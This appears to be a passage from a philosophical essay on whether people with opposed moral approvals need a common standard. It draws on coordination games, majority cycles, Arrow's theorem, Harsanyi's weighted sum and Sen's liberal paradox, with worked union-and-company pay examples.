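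Sinclair calls a concern a serious negotiating concern if a person endorses it on reflection, resists giving it up, regards it as very important and wants others to share it. An environmentalist's concern to preserve wilderness may be like this. He imagines two nations that both claim a small island in the river between them. The island is central to each nation's history and culture, and no independent fact gives either the better claim. Sinclair thinks each may refuse to toss a coin for it. Neither has to believe that its own concern matters more, since both can accept that nobody should lightly give up something so important to them. Standing firm may also give them time to find a better solution, such as sharing the island.

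If we apply this to the dogs, both experimenters may be entitled to refuse to compromise, and Sinclair accepts that. But many people will think that only the one who objects to the pain is entitled to refuse, however deeply her colleague cares about his method. Sinclair's account of serious concerns doesn't explain this difference. An expressivist can still condemn the colleague's refusal, because a claim about who may refuse to compromise is itself a moral claim. The demand for impartiality is a moral claim too. The expressivist can accept it for restaurants and reject it for cruelty, expressing her attitudes to two kinds of behaviour, but expressivism doesn't determine which attitudes she should have.

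Even a simple subjectivist can try something similar. Sepielli reports Devlin Russell's suggestion that a subjectivist might just *want* to compromise over dinner and be stubborn over dogs. Sepielli thinks this sounds like a poor justification only to people who have already rejected simple subjectivism. He is right that the position is consistent, but it has a problem the expressivist avoids. When the subjectivist says that she may stand firm, she means only that she approves of doing so, and the torturer can truthfully say the same about himself.

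### What would decide the matter

The argument is therefore strongest against a subjectivist who thinks that everyone's approvals count equally and that only their strength matters. If the two experimenters care equally about getting their way and she leaves the dogs out, she has to toss a coin. An idealising subjectivist has an advantage if the colleague would give up the painful method once he vividly imagined the pain. If he wouldn't, the subjectivist still has two conflicting informed approvals, and must appeal to importance or impartial motives to explain why one of them may prevail. Expressivists can largely escape the argument, because they don't have to say that anyone's approval makes cruelty wrong.

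*Robust realism*, a handout, notes that a determined subjectivist could also deny that people may stand firm in moral conflicts. Few people would agree with her in the case of the dogs.

Realists can't claim much more from the argument either. Faraci observes that it leaves out error theorists, who agree with Enoch that moral judgements are about independent facts but think there are no such facts. So they can't accept the moral premise that someone may stand firm. Naturalists, who think moral facts are a kind of natural fact, can accept the whole argument without adopting Enoch's view that moral facts are over and above nature. Moreso also defends the objectivity of morality while finding the arguments for non-natural moral facts inconclusive. In an introductory essay, *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch himself says that the ways in which morality seems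 objective show only that moral talk aspires to objectivity. Much religious talk seems to do so as well, and atheism may still be true.

Some critics have raised a moral objection to realism in turn. If wrongness depends on non-natural facts, a realist who learned that there are none would apparently have to stop thinking that cruelty is wrong. But someone can accept a conditional without being prepared to draw its conclusion on learning that its condition is met. If I know that the train leaves at nine, I can infer that it leaves at nine even if the timetable is wrong. If I then discovered that the timetable was wrong, I would give up that conditional and check the time. Similarly, a realist who stopped believing in non-natural facts could keep his view that cruelty is wrong and give up his theory of what makes it wrong.

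To show that moral content makes a difference by itself, Enoch would need pairs of cases, one moral and one not, that match in importance, in the need to cooperate and in who else is affected. Manne and Sobel rely on their own reactions to such pairs, and they admit that their conclusion depends on other people sharing them. If most people felt no more entitled to insist in the moral cases than in the others, Enoch's argument would lose its main support. Even if they did feel more entitled, he would still have to show that his realist explanation was better than Björnsson and Francén Olinder's, which relies only on what moral attitudes are for.

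## When incompatible approvals call for a common standard

People with opposite approvals need a common standard only in some circumstances, and even then something simpler may be enough. The friends in Enoch's example have to choose between tennis and a film only because they want to spend the afternoon together. If each went off alone, both could do as they liked. Many moral disagreements can be left unsettled just as easily. A vegetarian and a butcher can be neighbours for forty years, each thinking the other wrong about meat.

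### Disagreeing without getting in each other's way

Dreier describes two cases in which disagreements have very different practical effects. In one, a man thinks we ought to save the whales, while a woman thinks this isn't worth doing and our resources should go elsewhere. The more he succeeds, the more he thwarts her, so their disagreement is also a practical clash.

In the other case, two people have headaches and only one dose of painkiller is left. One thinks people ought to put up with pain without drugs, and the other thinks people ought to take them. Their disagreement is convenient, because the first leaves the painkiller for the second. If they agreed that each of them ought to try to get it, they would clash.

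Dreier explains the difference by the kind of norm involved. Some norms give everybody the same aim, such as that there should be more whales. People who disagree about such a norm tend to get in each other's way. Other norms give each person an aim of their own, such as curing their own headache, and people who share one of these may compete. Dreier uses the cases to argue that disagreement can't simply consist in a practical clash. They also show that bringing people's approvals into agreement can lead them to compete for the same painkiller, although Stevenson thought such agreement would end a dispute about value.

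Small changes to the cases would reverse the results. The person who disapproves of drugs might feel strongly enough to flush the last dose down the sink. If the two people who disagree about whales each had their own money, he could give his to the whales and she could give hers to a hospital. They would still clash over a ban on whaling, because it would be in force for both of them or for neither.

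Stevenson noticed that people often leave a difference in attitude alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that they have many more motives for arguing it out when they need to act together. His examples include a couple planning a party, where Mrs A wants to invite the elite and Mr A wants to invite his old friends. John wants to play football, but his mother thinks it is too dangerous. A museum's curator wants to buy contemporary pictures, while some of his advisers prefer old masters. These people might have been happy to go on differing if they had not had to settle whom to invite, whether John could play and how to spend the museum's budget.

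### Five circumstances and some cheaper remedies

The need to act together is one of at least five circumstances that can stop people from leaving a difference alone. Even in these circumstances, people may not need a common standard. They may be able to separate and each follow their own approvals, toss a coin, or make a deal for that one occasion.

Sometimes one outcome has to hold for everybody. Mr and Mrs A can't invite different people to the same party, but they can give two parties, toss a coin, or agree that she will choose the guests and he will choose where they go on holiday. The museum can divide its budget. But a country's drivers can't each choose which side of the road to drive on without fatal crashes. A coin toss would still be a good way to choose the side, because nearly everyone cares more about driving on the same side than about which side it is. Drivers would then have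 to keep to the result every day, so it would become a rule.

A good may also be scarce, like the painkiller. Two people with similar headaches could split the dose, toss a coin for it, or agree that one will take it and the other will be let off the washing-up. If one has a migraine and the other has a slight ache, a coin toss seems a stupid way to decide, but anyone who says this already has a standard, that the worse pain should come first. The person with the slight ache may accept this standard or point out that he paid for the painkillers. Until one of them rejects the coin toss, they don't have to find out whether they agree about need and ownership.

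One person's choice can affect another even when they have nothing to share or decide together. Suppose a drummer practises above a family with a baby. He could move or soundproof his room, they could toss a coin to settle whether he plays tonight, or they could make a deal. The family might pay him to stop at seven, or he might pay them to put up with the noise until nine. Who pays depends on whether he has a right to play or they have a right to quiet. If no rule settles this, their bargaining power depends only on how much trouble each could cause the other. So even a one-off deal may rely on a standard that someone else set earlier.

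The drummer and the family would also have to agree on which effects count. John's football affects his mother because she worries about it, and a man's choice of bedtime reading might upset a neighbour who just knew about it. If every effect like this counted, people could decide very little for themselves. The economist Amartya Sen developed this problem into a paradox about liberty.

People who deal with one another also need to predict each other's actions and make demands in terms the others understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes Velleman's view that reasons for action arise from a drive to be intelligible to one another, which social life requires. He thinks communities differ about what kinds of action there are. Suppose a builder says he will come on Tuesday. In his town this expresses a hope, but in his customer's town it is a promise.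 If he doesn't come, she will be furious and he won't understand why.

The builder and his customer could stop dealing with each other, or toss a coin over which town's meaning to use. A deal won't help much, because it consists of more promises, which they would first have to understand in the same way. But they don't need to share all their values. They can mean the same thing by a promise and still disagree about how bad it is to break one. Similarly, a shopkeeper doesn't have to share a devout customer's religion to predict that she won't come in on the Sabbath.

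Finally, somebody may have to judge between the parties. At a village show, one grower may think the best marrow is the largest, while another thinks it is the tastiest. The show can avoid the conflict by giving a prize for each quality, or the growers can agree to share one prize. The judge can also award the prize by tossing a coin, but then she hasn't judged the marrows, and the winner can't claim to have grown the better one.

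A judge needs a standard, but it can be her own. She might prefer large marrows and never say so. The growers need to share her standard only if they want to prepare for the show, check her decision, or complain that she departed from it. Whoever writes the pay report is in a similar position, except that she can't give the union and the company a prize each.

### The restaurant game

Stevenson's two diners show how well a coin toss can work and what it leaves unsettled. One, Smith, wants a restaurant with music, and the other, Jones, wants a quiet one. Suppose each man values eating together at his favourite restaurant at 2, eating together at the other at 1, and going to different restaurants at 0. In the table, Smith's number comes first.

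| | Jones goes to the music | Jones goes to the quiet place |
|---|---|---|
| Smith goes to the music | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Smith goes to the quiet place | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If they can't talk beforehand and both insist on their favourites, they eat apart and get nothing. The same happens if both give way. There are two equilibria in which they meet, one at the restaurant with music and one at the quiet restaurant. In each, neither man could do better by changing only his own choice. But they can't tell from this which restaurant to go to.

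In another equilibrium, each man leaves his choice to chance. Let *q* be the probability that Jones goes to the music. Smith then expects 2*q* from going there and 1 − *q* from going to the quiet place. He is willing to leave the choice to chance only if these are equal, which they are when *q* is 1/3. The same reasoning applies to Jones, so each man goes to his own favourite two times in three.

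They then meet at the music with probability 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9, and at the quiet place with the same probability. They miss each other five times in nine. Smith can expect

2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3,

and so can Jones. This is less than the 1 that either would get from a meal at the restaurant he likes less.

Suppose they toss a coin that both can see, and take heads to mean the music and tails to mean the quiet place. They always meet, and each can expect half of 2 plus half of 1, which is 1.5. They don't need anybody to enforce the result, because if the coin lands heads, Jones gets 1 by going to the music and 0 by going to the quiet place alone.

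Randomness alone wouldn't help them this much. If each tossed his own coin in private, they would meet only half the time and could expect 0.75 each. Smith would then do better to ignore his coin and always go to the music, for an average of 1. The visible coin works because both men see it land and take the result to mean the same thing. Smith could fairly complain if Jones ignored their shared rule about where to go, but they still have no common standard for judging restaurants.

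The coin also works only because each man would rather eat at the restaurant he likes less than eat alone. Suppose Jones hates loud music so much that a meal there would be worth −1 to him. If the coin lands heads, he will stay away unless he has promised to go and cares about keeping his word. Serious moral conflicts are often like this. The experimenter who objects to hurting dogs would presumably rather have no experiment than lose a toss and take part in a painful one.

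### From a settlement to a standard

A single coin toss leaves Smith and Jones free to do something else next week. If they eat together every Friday, they have a reason to want a more regular arrangement. Over ten Fridays, there is about a one-in-three chance that a fair coin will give one of them his favourite restaurant at least seven times. Taking turns gives each man an average of 1.5 without this risk.

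After a few weeks, each can use "it's my turn" as a reason against the other. They will also have to interpret the rule. If Smith is ill on his Friday, does he get the next one? If they bring a guest who can't stand music, does Jones use up a turn? By answering questions like these, they would gradually build a standard for sharing evenings, even if neither meant to.

Bargaining afresh each time also takes time and strains tempers. Suppose that arguing about where to eat before they toss the coin lowers what each man can expect from 1.5 to 0.9. Jones would then be better off going to the music every Friday without discussion, since that would give him 1. He would prefer to take turns, but he might have to argue for that too. This helps to explain why people keep to rules that plainly favour somebody else.

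Making separate arrangements takes much more effort as a group grows. If each pair of people made their own arrangement, a group of ten would need 45 arrangements and a group of a hundred would need 4,950. Separate arrangements may still be worth the effort when people want very different things, but a group of a hundred will usually prefer a general rule, even a rather crude one.

The demand to treat like cases alike has a different source. Suppose the museum buys a landscape from one dealer and turns down a very similar one from another. The second dealer asks what was wrong with hers. The curator might say the first picture was in better condition. He has then begun to state a standard, and she can look for other purchases that don't fit it. If he says only that he had already spent the money, she may have no complaint about his judgement of her picture.

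A coin toss produces a winner and a loser even when their cases are alike, but people often accept it because each had the same chance. Equal chances can therefore sometimes satisfy the demand to treat like cases alike. When people want reasons instead, they have to decide which cases are alike. The union may say that two machinists are alike if they do the same work, while the company may say that they must also produce the same amount. Both can sincerely agree that like cases deserve like treatment and still disagree just as much about pay.

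### Wong on what morality is for

If people who live together face these problems every day, they will probably develop common standards whether or not they agree about what is good. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, David Wong (2023) makes the need for such standards central to his account of morality. He thinks moralities grow out of human culture because people need to promote and regulate cooperation and to have coherent motives. More than one morality can meet these needs, so he thinks more than one can be true, but he denies that every morality is true.

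In an earlier version of the theory, he described the second function differently. According to a review of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he took morality's function to be promoting social cooperation and individual flourishing. He also thought that people naturally have motives ranging from the more selfish to the more altruistic. A morality that ignored people's self-interest would therefore be hard to live by.

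Wong used this to explain why any plausible morality will value reciprocity, or returning good for good in some proportion. In the diners' case, if Smith insisted on his own turns but never went along with Jones's, Jones would soon stop eating with him. But people who value reciprocity can still disagree about what counts as a fair return. The machinists may expect pay that keeps its buying power, while the managers may think the going rate is enough. Wong allowed for similar differences between whole societies, which may share values such as individual rights and social utility but rank them differently.

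One worry about this account is that a cruel standard can coordinate people very well. In a rigid caste society, everyone may know exactly what to expect from everyone else. Wong can reply that such a society fails at morality's other function if it prevents many of its members from flourishing. This is a good reply, but it relies on more than the need for coordination. Someone who cares only about order could accept everything Wong says about cooperation and see nothing wrong with the castes.

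The philosopher David Copp relied on a society's needs in a similar way. On his view, a moral code is justified in a society if rationality would require the society to select it. This depends partly on the society's values, but mostly on needs that Copp thought all societies share, such as maintaining their population and system of cooperation across generations. He therefore expected justified codes to be much alike, and all of them to promote people's survival, self-respect and friendships. But a society's needs may differ from those of each member. A man who makes a good living by breaking agreements may not care whether the system of cooperation outlasts him.

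It may also be unclear which society's needs matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people usually belong to several groups, and a woman's religion and her nation may have opposite values about abortion. Each group might cooperate better if its members kept to one standard, but she would then have two standards to keep to and no way to choose between them.

### Williams on distance

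Wong's account applies most easily to people who have to live together. Bernard Williams was also interested in how people should judge those they could never live alongside. He called a confrontation with another outlook real if we could adopt that outlook without losing our grip on reality, and notional if we know about the outlook but couldn't really live by it. Our confrontation with the outlook of a medieval samurai is notional, and Williams thought it would be inappropriate to call that outlook just or unjust.

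Williams called this view the relativism of distance. Gray (2024) explains in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment* that, on this view, people may assess other societies of their own time and the recent past but should keep quiet about the rest. Miranda Fricker has argued that the view doesn't deliver the results Williams wanted about which societies we can appraise. Gray thinks a new interpretation of what Williams meant by an outlook can answer her objection.

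None of the five circumstances arises between us and the samurai. We don't have to reach a decision with him or share anything scarce, and he can't hear our complaints. So Williams was right if he meant that we and the samurai don't need a common standard. But his critics ask why this should stop us from thinking that the samurai's outlook was unjust. Our own standard is enough for that judgment, though we would need a common one if we wanted to hold him to it, which we can't do because he has been dead for centuries.

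A real confrontation between outlooks needn't involve a practical clash. A woman in Leeds could become a Buddhist without losing her grip on reality, and she could spend her life considering it without interfering with any Buddhist. By contrast, a mining company may want to dig up a hill that a local community considers sacred. Perhaps neither side could seriously take up the other's outlook, but even if they stopped calling each other unjust, they would still have to settle what happens to the hill.

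Williams also thought that people in a real confrontation might have no rational way to resolve their disagreement. Some objectivists reply that a confrontation is real because the two outlooks have something in common, which might provide a basis for resolving it. It might, but being able to imagine living as someone else does gives people little in common. A person could easily picture herself as a nun or as a mother of five and still not know how to rank the two lives.

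### Preferring to fight

The company and the community need a common standard only if they want something that a standard would help them get, such as avoiding a fight. The company may be strong enough to take the hill by force, and it may not mind doing so.

The restaurant game has a milder version of this problem. Smith could drive to the restaurant with music, switch off his phone and wait. Jones would do best to follow, since eating there with Smith is worth 1 to him and eating alone is worth 0. Smith would then get 2, more than the 1.5 he would average by tossing the coin, so nothing in the game gives him a reason to toss it.

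The obvious reply is that getting one's way by force is expensive and uncertain. Suppose Jones won't give in so easily and they have to fight it out, with the winner choosing the restaurant. If Smith wins with probability *p* and the quarrel costs him *c*, he can expect

2*p* + (1 − *p*) − *c* = 1 + *p* − *c*.

This is better than the coin's 1.5 only if *p* is more than 0.5 + *c*. If the quarrel loses him 0.3, he needs a better than 80 per cent chance of winning. Hobbes would add that the strong tend to overrate their chances, since even the weakest can find allies. But this reply depends on the values of *p* and *c*. A large army facing a small village may be almost certain to win and lose little in the fight.

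The army's officers need rules among themselves, or they couldn't fight together. They may also give the villagers rules, so that the villagers know what to do without being watched. But if the villagers can't complain when the army breaks its own rules, they have a list of commands rather than a common standard.

The army might still want the villagers to think that its rules have some authority, and an agreement made out of fear may not persuade them of that. The army has a reason to offer terms the villagers could accept as fair if it needs their willing help, but not if fear gets it everything it wants.

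A different reply is that the army ought not to use force, whatever it wants. Wong argues that serious moral disagreement is inevitable, so any adequate morality will include a value he calls accommodation. People who have this value try to keep peaceful relationships with those they disagree with, learn from them and compromise. Wong thinks morality exists partly to promote cooperation, so he can say that an army that cares nothing for accommodation has an inadequate morality.

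He had earlier proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. When the parties share no standard, this principle would often require the stronger to leave the weaker alone. For example, a country that values free speech might be unable to justify its interference to one that restricts the press for the good of the community. The principle is less helpful in the dispute over the hill. The company would interfere with the community by digging, and the community would interfere with the company by stopping it. Perhaps neither could justify its interference to the other.

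These are good reasons to condemn the army, and both realists and expressivists can use them. But they don't show that the army is acting against its own approvals. Anyone who argues that the army needs a common standard *because* it ought to live peacefully with the villagers is already judging it by a standard it may not share.

The weaker party may also reject a common standard. Suppose the company offers the union a rule that ties pay to the local going rate for ten years. The rule would apply equally to both sides, save them the trouble of bargaining, and let each hold the other to it. The machinists might still prefer a month's strike. Even if they very much want a common standard, they could think this one worse than having none.

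## Whether separate approvals can be combined into one standard

If the machinists and the company reject each other's standards of fairness, they could try to build a shared one from both sides' approvals. They would need a rule that turns everybody's approvals into a single verdict or ranking. Social choice theory is the study of such rules, and some of its best-known results concern what they can't do.

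### Two parties and two verdicts

The pay report has to call the rise fair or not fair. The union approves of one verdict and the company of the other. A rule for combining their approvals should presumably treat the parties alike, so that it doesn't matter who holds which opinion. It should also treat the verdicts alike, so that if both parties switched sides, the result would switch too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that satisfies these two conditions and two others.

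In the pay dispute, these two conditions guarantee a tie. Suppose the rule gives the verdict "fair" when the union says "fair" and the company says "not fair". If the two exchanged opinions, the verdict would have to stay the same, because it doesn't matter who holds which opinion. But it would also have to change, because both have switched sides. The rule therefore can't favour either verdict.

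Counting people instead of parties would break the tie. If the plant has 400 machinists and 12 managers, "fair" will probably win easily. The company might reply that its owners should vote too, perhaps in proportion to their shares. The result then depends on who can vote and how many votes each voter gets, and the parties' opinions about the rise don't settle that.

### Majority cycles

Adding a third party can break a tie, but it can also cause a new problem. Suppose the company can afford only one of three things: the pay rise, new machinery or a payment into the pension fund. The union, the managers and the company's pensioners each have a vote.

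| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Rise | Pensions | Machinery |
| Managers | Machinery | Rise | Pensions |
| Pensioners | Pensions | Machinery | Rise |

Each ranking makes sense, since the union's machinists will retire one day, the managers would rather keep good workers than pay former ones, and the pensioners want the firm to stay in business. But the union and the managers prefer the rise to pensions, the union and the pensioners prefer pensions to machinery, and the managers and the pensioners prefer machinery to the rise. So every option loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

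The parties could vote on two of the options and then vote between the winner and the third. In this example, however, the option left out of the first vote always wins the second, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result.

Cycles may be uncommon in practice. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more frequent as the number of voters and options grew, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from this assumption can make them much rarer. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black identified a case in which cycles can't occur. Suppose the options are rises of 2, 4 and 6 per cent, and each party likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats or ties with every other option. If the managers want 2, the pensioners 4 and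 the union 6, the result is 4 per cent.

That result depends on who is voting, even if it looks like a reasonable compromise. If two more union branches joined and also wanted 6 per cent, the voter in the middle would want 6 per cent too.

### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions he placed on a rule in what is now their standard form:

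- **Unrestricted domain:** The rule gives a result however people rank the options.
- **Social ordering:** The result is a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking puts it higher.
- **Non-dictatorship:** There is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** If nobody changes how they rank two options against each other, the combined ranking of those two doesn't change either.

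Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions, though rules that meet four of them are easy to find.

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair of options | Social ordering |
| Majority vote, but only for rankings like those in Black's example | Unrestricted domain |
| A ranking fixed in advance | Weak Pareto |
| One person's ranking | Non-dictatorship |
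| The Borda count | Independence |

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and some of them aren't always needed. If several people are dividing a pie and each is known to want the biggest slice, the rule needn't work for generous people. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a sensible decision by the union, the managers and the pensioners, but it does show that any rule they use will violate at least one of the conditions, and they may disagree about which one to give up.

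A rule based only on people's rankings also leaves out facts that most of us think are relevant. In the encyclopedia's example, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and Paul favors a proposal to give him some of Peter's money, while Peter opposes it. If Paul were the rich one, he would still favor it and Peter would still oppose it, so the rule would have to give the same answer in both cases. Arrow's conditions allow a rule to depend on who is poor, but then approvals are no longer its only input, and someone has to decide how much poverty matters.

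### What the Borda count gives up

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. With three options, a first place gets 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1. In the dispute over the rise, machinery and pensions, each option gets 6 points, so Borda's method gives a three-way tie where majority voting gave a cycle.

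If the union then loses faith in the pension fund and ranks machinery second, machinery gets 7 points, the rise 6 and pensions 5. Machinery has moved ahead of the rise, which the independence condition forbids because all three parties still rank those two as they did before.

One could defend the method on the ground that an option's place in a ranking is weak evidence of how strongly people feel. Someone who puts a third option between two others may well see a bigger gap between those two than someone who ranks them next to each other. The evidence is weak because it depends on which other options happen to be on the list.

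Voters can also sometimes gain by lying under the Borda count. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four options, with 4 points for a first place. One voter puts A first and B second, and the other two put B first and A second, so B leads by 11 points to 10. If the first voter falsely ranks B last, B drops to 9 and A wins. Borda is said to have replied indignantly that he intended his scheme for honest people. But in the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that somebody will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences under any rule that always picks one winner, allows at least three options to win, accepts any rankings and gives nobody complete control.

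Another approach is to ask people for grades, such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor". With an odd number of voters, we can rank the options by their middle grade, and this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. However, the voters have to mean the same thing by the grades, so they need a common standard for grading before they can use grades to build a common standard of fairness. If the union calls any rise below 6 per cent "poor", while the managers use the word only for offers that would bankrupt the firm, we learn little by comparing their grades. A theorem closely related to Arrow's applies when people's thresholds for the grades can differ widely.

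### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Rankings don't show that the machinists need the rise badly while the managers only mildly prefer machinery. Nash measured such differences by people's choices between gambles, and the economist John Harsanyi used the same kind of utility to rank options for a whole group. Abram Bergson had recommended ranking them by any formula that fits one's own ethical or political values. Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, leaves much less freedom. His theorem assumes that

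1. each person's preferences between gambles are consistent enough to represent by utilities, with a gamble worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities;
2. the social ranking has the same structure;
3. if everybody is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking puts them level.

It follows that the social ranking is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

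The reason is fairly simple. Suppose the union values the pay rise at 10 and machinery at 0, and the company values the rise at 0 and machinery at 4. A coin toss between the two is worth 5 to the union and 2 to the company. By the second condition, its social value is halfway between those of the rise and machinery. By the third, any other prospect worth 5 to the union and 2 to the company must have the same social value. The same reasoning works for every pair of prospects and every probability, and only a formula of the form

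*a* × (union's utility) + *b* × (company's utility),

perhaps with a constant added, can satisfy all these requirements. Multiplying the two utilities together, for example, would not.

The second condition is open to question. If two equally deserving machinists want the same day off, many people would think it better to toss a coin than to just give the day to one of them. But if the social ranking ranks the two outcomes equally, the second condition implies that the toss is no better than either. A defender could say that a fair chance is part of what each machinist gets, so their utilities should already include it.

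### Where the weights come from

Even if the parties accept Harsanyi's conditions, they still have to choose the weights *a* and *b*. If both are 1, the rise scores 10 and machinery scores 4, so the rise wins. If all the company's utilities are then multiplied by 3, the rise still scores 10, but machinery scores 12 and wins.

Multiplying the company's utilities by 3 doesn't change its preferences, because utilities like Nash's have no natural unit. If the company was indifferent between a cheaper machine worth 2 and a coin toss between the rise and the better machinery, it still is, since both are now worth 6. Keeping the original numbers and changing *b* from 1 to 3 would have had the same effect. So the parties' preferences, even including their choices between gambles, don't determine the weights.

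In a related result, Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even if we know how strong each person's preferences are relative to that person's other preferences. We also need a way to compare different people.

One suggestion is to give each party's best option a value of 1 and its worst 0. The rise and machinery then tie at 1 each. But suppose somebody adds closing the plant to the list, and on the original scales the union values closure at −10 and the company at −16. The rise is now worth 1 to the union and 0.8 to the company, while machinery is worth 0.5 to the union and 1 to the company. Adding closure, which neither side wants, has broken the tie in favour of the rise, by 1.8 to 1.5. This method also gives everyone the same range, whether they care intensely about the outcome or hardly at all.

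Harsanyi offered a different argument for equal weights. According to the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he thought that a person's impartial preferences should be those she would have if she were equally likely to be anyone in the society. If she were rational, she would then choose whatever gave the highest average utility. But she would still have to compare a machinist's gain with a manager's. Like Rawls's choice made in ignorance, hers assumes from the start that everyone counts equally. It also matters that she is equally likely to be any person, because if she were equally likely to be in either party, the 400 machinists would together count for no more than the 12 managers.

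Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Yew-Kwang Ng argues that such comparisons are possible, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If we treat this increase as one unit for everybody, we can add up different people's gains. Common sense supports Ng, since most of us are confident that one person's migraine is worse than another's slight headache. Still, someone might ask why a person who notices finer differences should count for more. The units also measure only happiness, but the managers may approve of paying the going rate because they think it right, not because it would make them happy.

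Even if people's values can be compared, we still have to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose the original numbers measure both sides on one scale, and a third option, a smaller rise with a cheaper machine, is worth 3 to each side. A rule that picks the highest total favours the full rise, which totals 10. A rule adapted from Rawls, which ranks options by how well off the worst-off party would be, favours the third option, because the other two each leave one side with 0.

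### Sen's two readers

People might avoid many of these comparisons if each person's approval settled matters that are mainly their own business. Someone who wants pink walls, for instance, shouldn't have to win a vote among the neighbours. But Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that letting people decide even a few such matters for themselves can conflict with what everybody prefers.

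His example has two readers, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it. Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so his reading it ranks above nobody's reading it.
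2. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers not to read it, so nobody's reading it ranks above his reading it.
3. Both men prefer that Prude reads it than that Lewd does, so Prude's reading it ranks above Lewd's reading it.

These three rankings form a cycle. If Prude reads the book, he would rather not have read it. If nobody reads it, Lewd would rather read it himself. If Lewd reads it, both would rather Prude had read it instead.

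The obvious response is to ignore Prude's wishes about what Lewd reads and Lewd's about what Prude reads. They would then no longer agree on the third step, but we would need a standard for deciding which approvals to discount as meddlesome. John's mother, who worries when he plays football, might object that her concern isn't meddling.

Hillinger and Lapham thought that liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of free choice when a person's choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, pointed out that liberalism would then defend people's freedom only when nobody objected, and would add nothing to the protection of privacy or minority rights, where people most need it.

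Others think Sen misdescribed rights. On an approach associated with Robert Nozick, a right lets a person fix certain features of the world, and doesn't determine how society should rank the results. *A Sort of Paretian Liberalism* (Subramanian 2021) develops an account along these lines. Lewd may then read the book and Prude may leave it alone, and neither has to show that this is the best outcome. This seems a more natural way to think about rights. But both men would still prefer that Prude read the book instead of Lewd. They could agree to this, though Prude would then be tempted not to read it.

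### Choosing a rule

Each of these methods leaves people something to choose, and they may disagree about that choice for the same reasons they disagreed in the first place. Two voters choosing between two options can vote in four combinations. If ties are allowed, a rule can give any of three results for each combination, so there are 3⁴, or 81, possible rules. With three voters there are 6,561. Most of these rules are silly, but ruling them out already requires a judgement about what a good rule would do.

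The union and the company could try to vote on which rule to use. The union wants one vote for each person, and the company wants one for each party. If everyone at the plant votes on this, the union's rule wins. If each party has one vote, they tie. To settle which vote counts, they would need another rule, and they could disagree about that one too.

The same problem arises in deciding who belongs to the group. The foreign labourers whom the townspeople left out can't vote to be included unless somebody has already let them vote. Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming a fixed set of people at the start. Anyone using it has to decide whom to include and how to compare them, so approvals alone can't determine a common standard.

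### Ways to stop the regress

People often agree about procedures when they disagree about results. A club's members may argue every year about where to hold the dinner and never doubt that the majority should decide. One reason is that they don't know which side they will be on next time. Suppose three people will face many choices between two options, each person is equally likely to favour either option, and their preferences are independent. Under majority rule, each gets her way unless both of the others disagree with her, so she wins three times in four. If they drew lots each time to let one person decide, she would win two times in three. If any one of them could veto a change, she would win five times in eight.

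The managers can't use this argument if they expect the machinists to outvote them every time. The argument also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, weighting votes in proportion to stakes maximizes total utility. Setting those weights brings back the problem of comparing different people's stakes.

People can also agree to use a rule without agreeing on why it is good, because some rules do well by several standards. With two options, someone who cares about equal treatment can support majority rule because of May's theorem, and someone who cares about total satisfaction can support it if the stakes are equal. A realist might support it because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If three people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority has about a 65 per cent chance. If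 each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority's chance falls to about 35 per cent.

Similarly, the parties may not need exact weights. Suppose a slightly smaller rise would leave enough for the machinery, and is worth 9 to the union and 4 to the company. Compared with the full rise, the union loses 1 and the company gains 4, so the smaller rise has the higher weighted sum as long as a unit of the union's utility counts for less than four times as much as a unit of the company's. The two sides could disagree a good deal about the weights and still choose the same option.

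A subjectivist might also accept the regress but deny that it is a problem. If approval can settle what is good, it can also settle which rule is good, and a person doesn't need another rule to prove that she approves of this one. She can stop where her own approvals stop, just as the cellist eventually has to choose a job without consulting another version of herself. This answer is consistent for one person. But if the union ultimately approves of one vote per person and the company ultimately approves of one vote per party, they still have no common rule.

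## One output for parties with opposed interests

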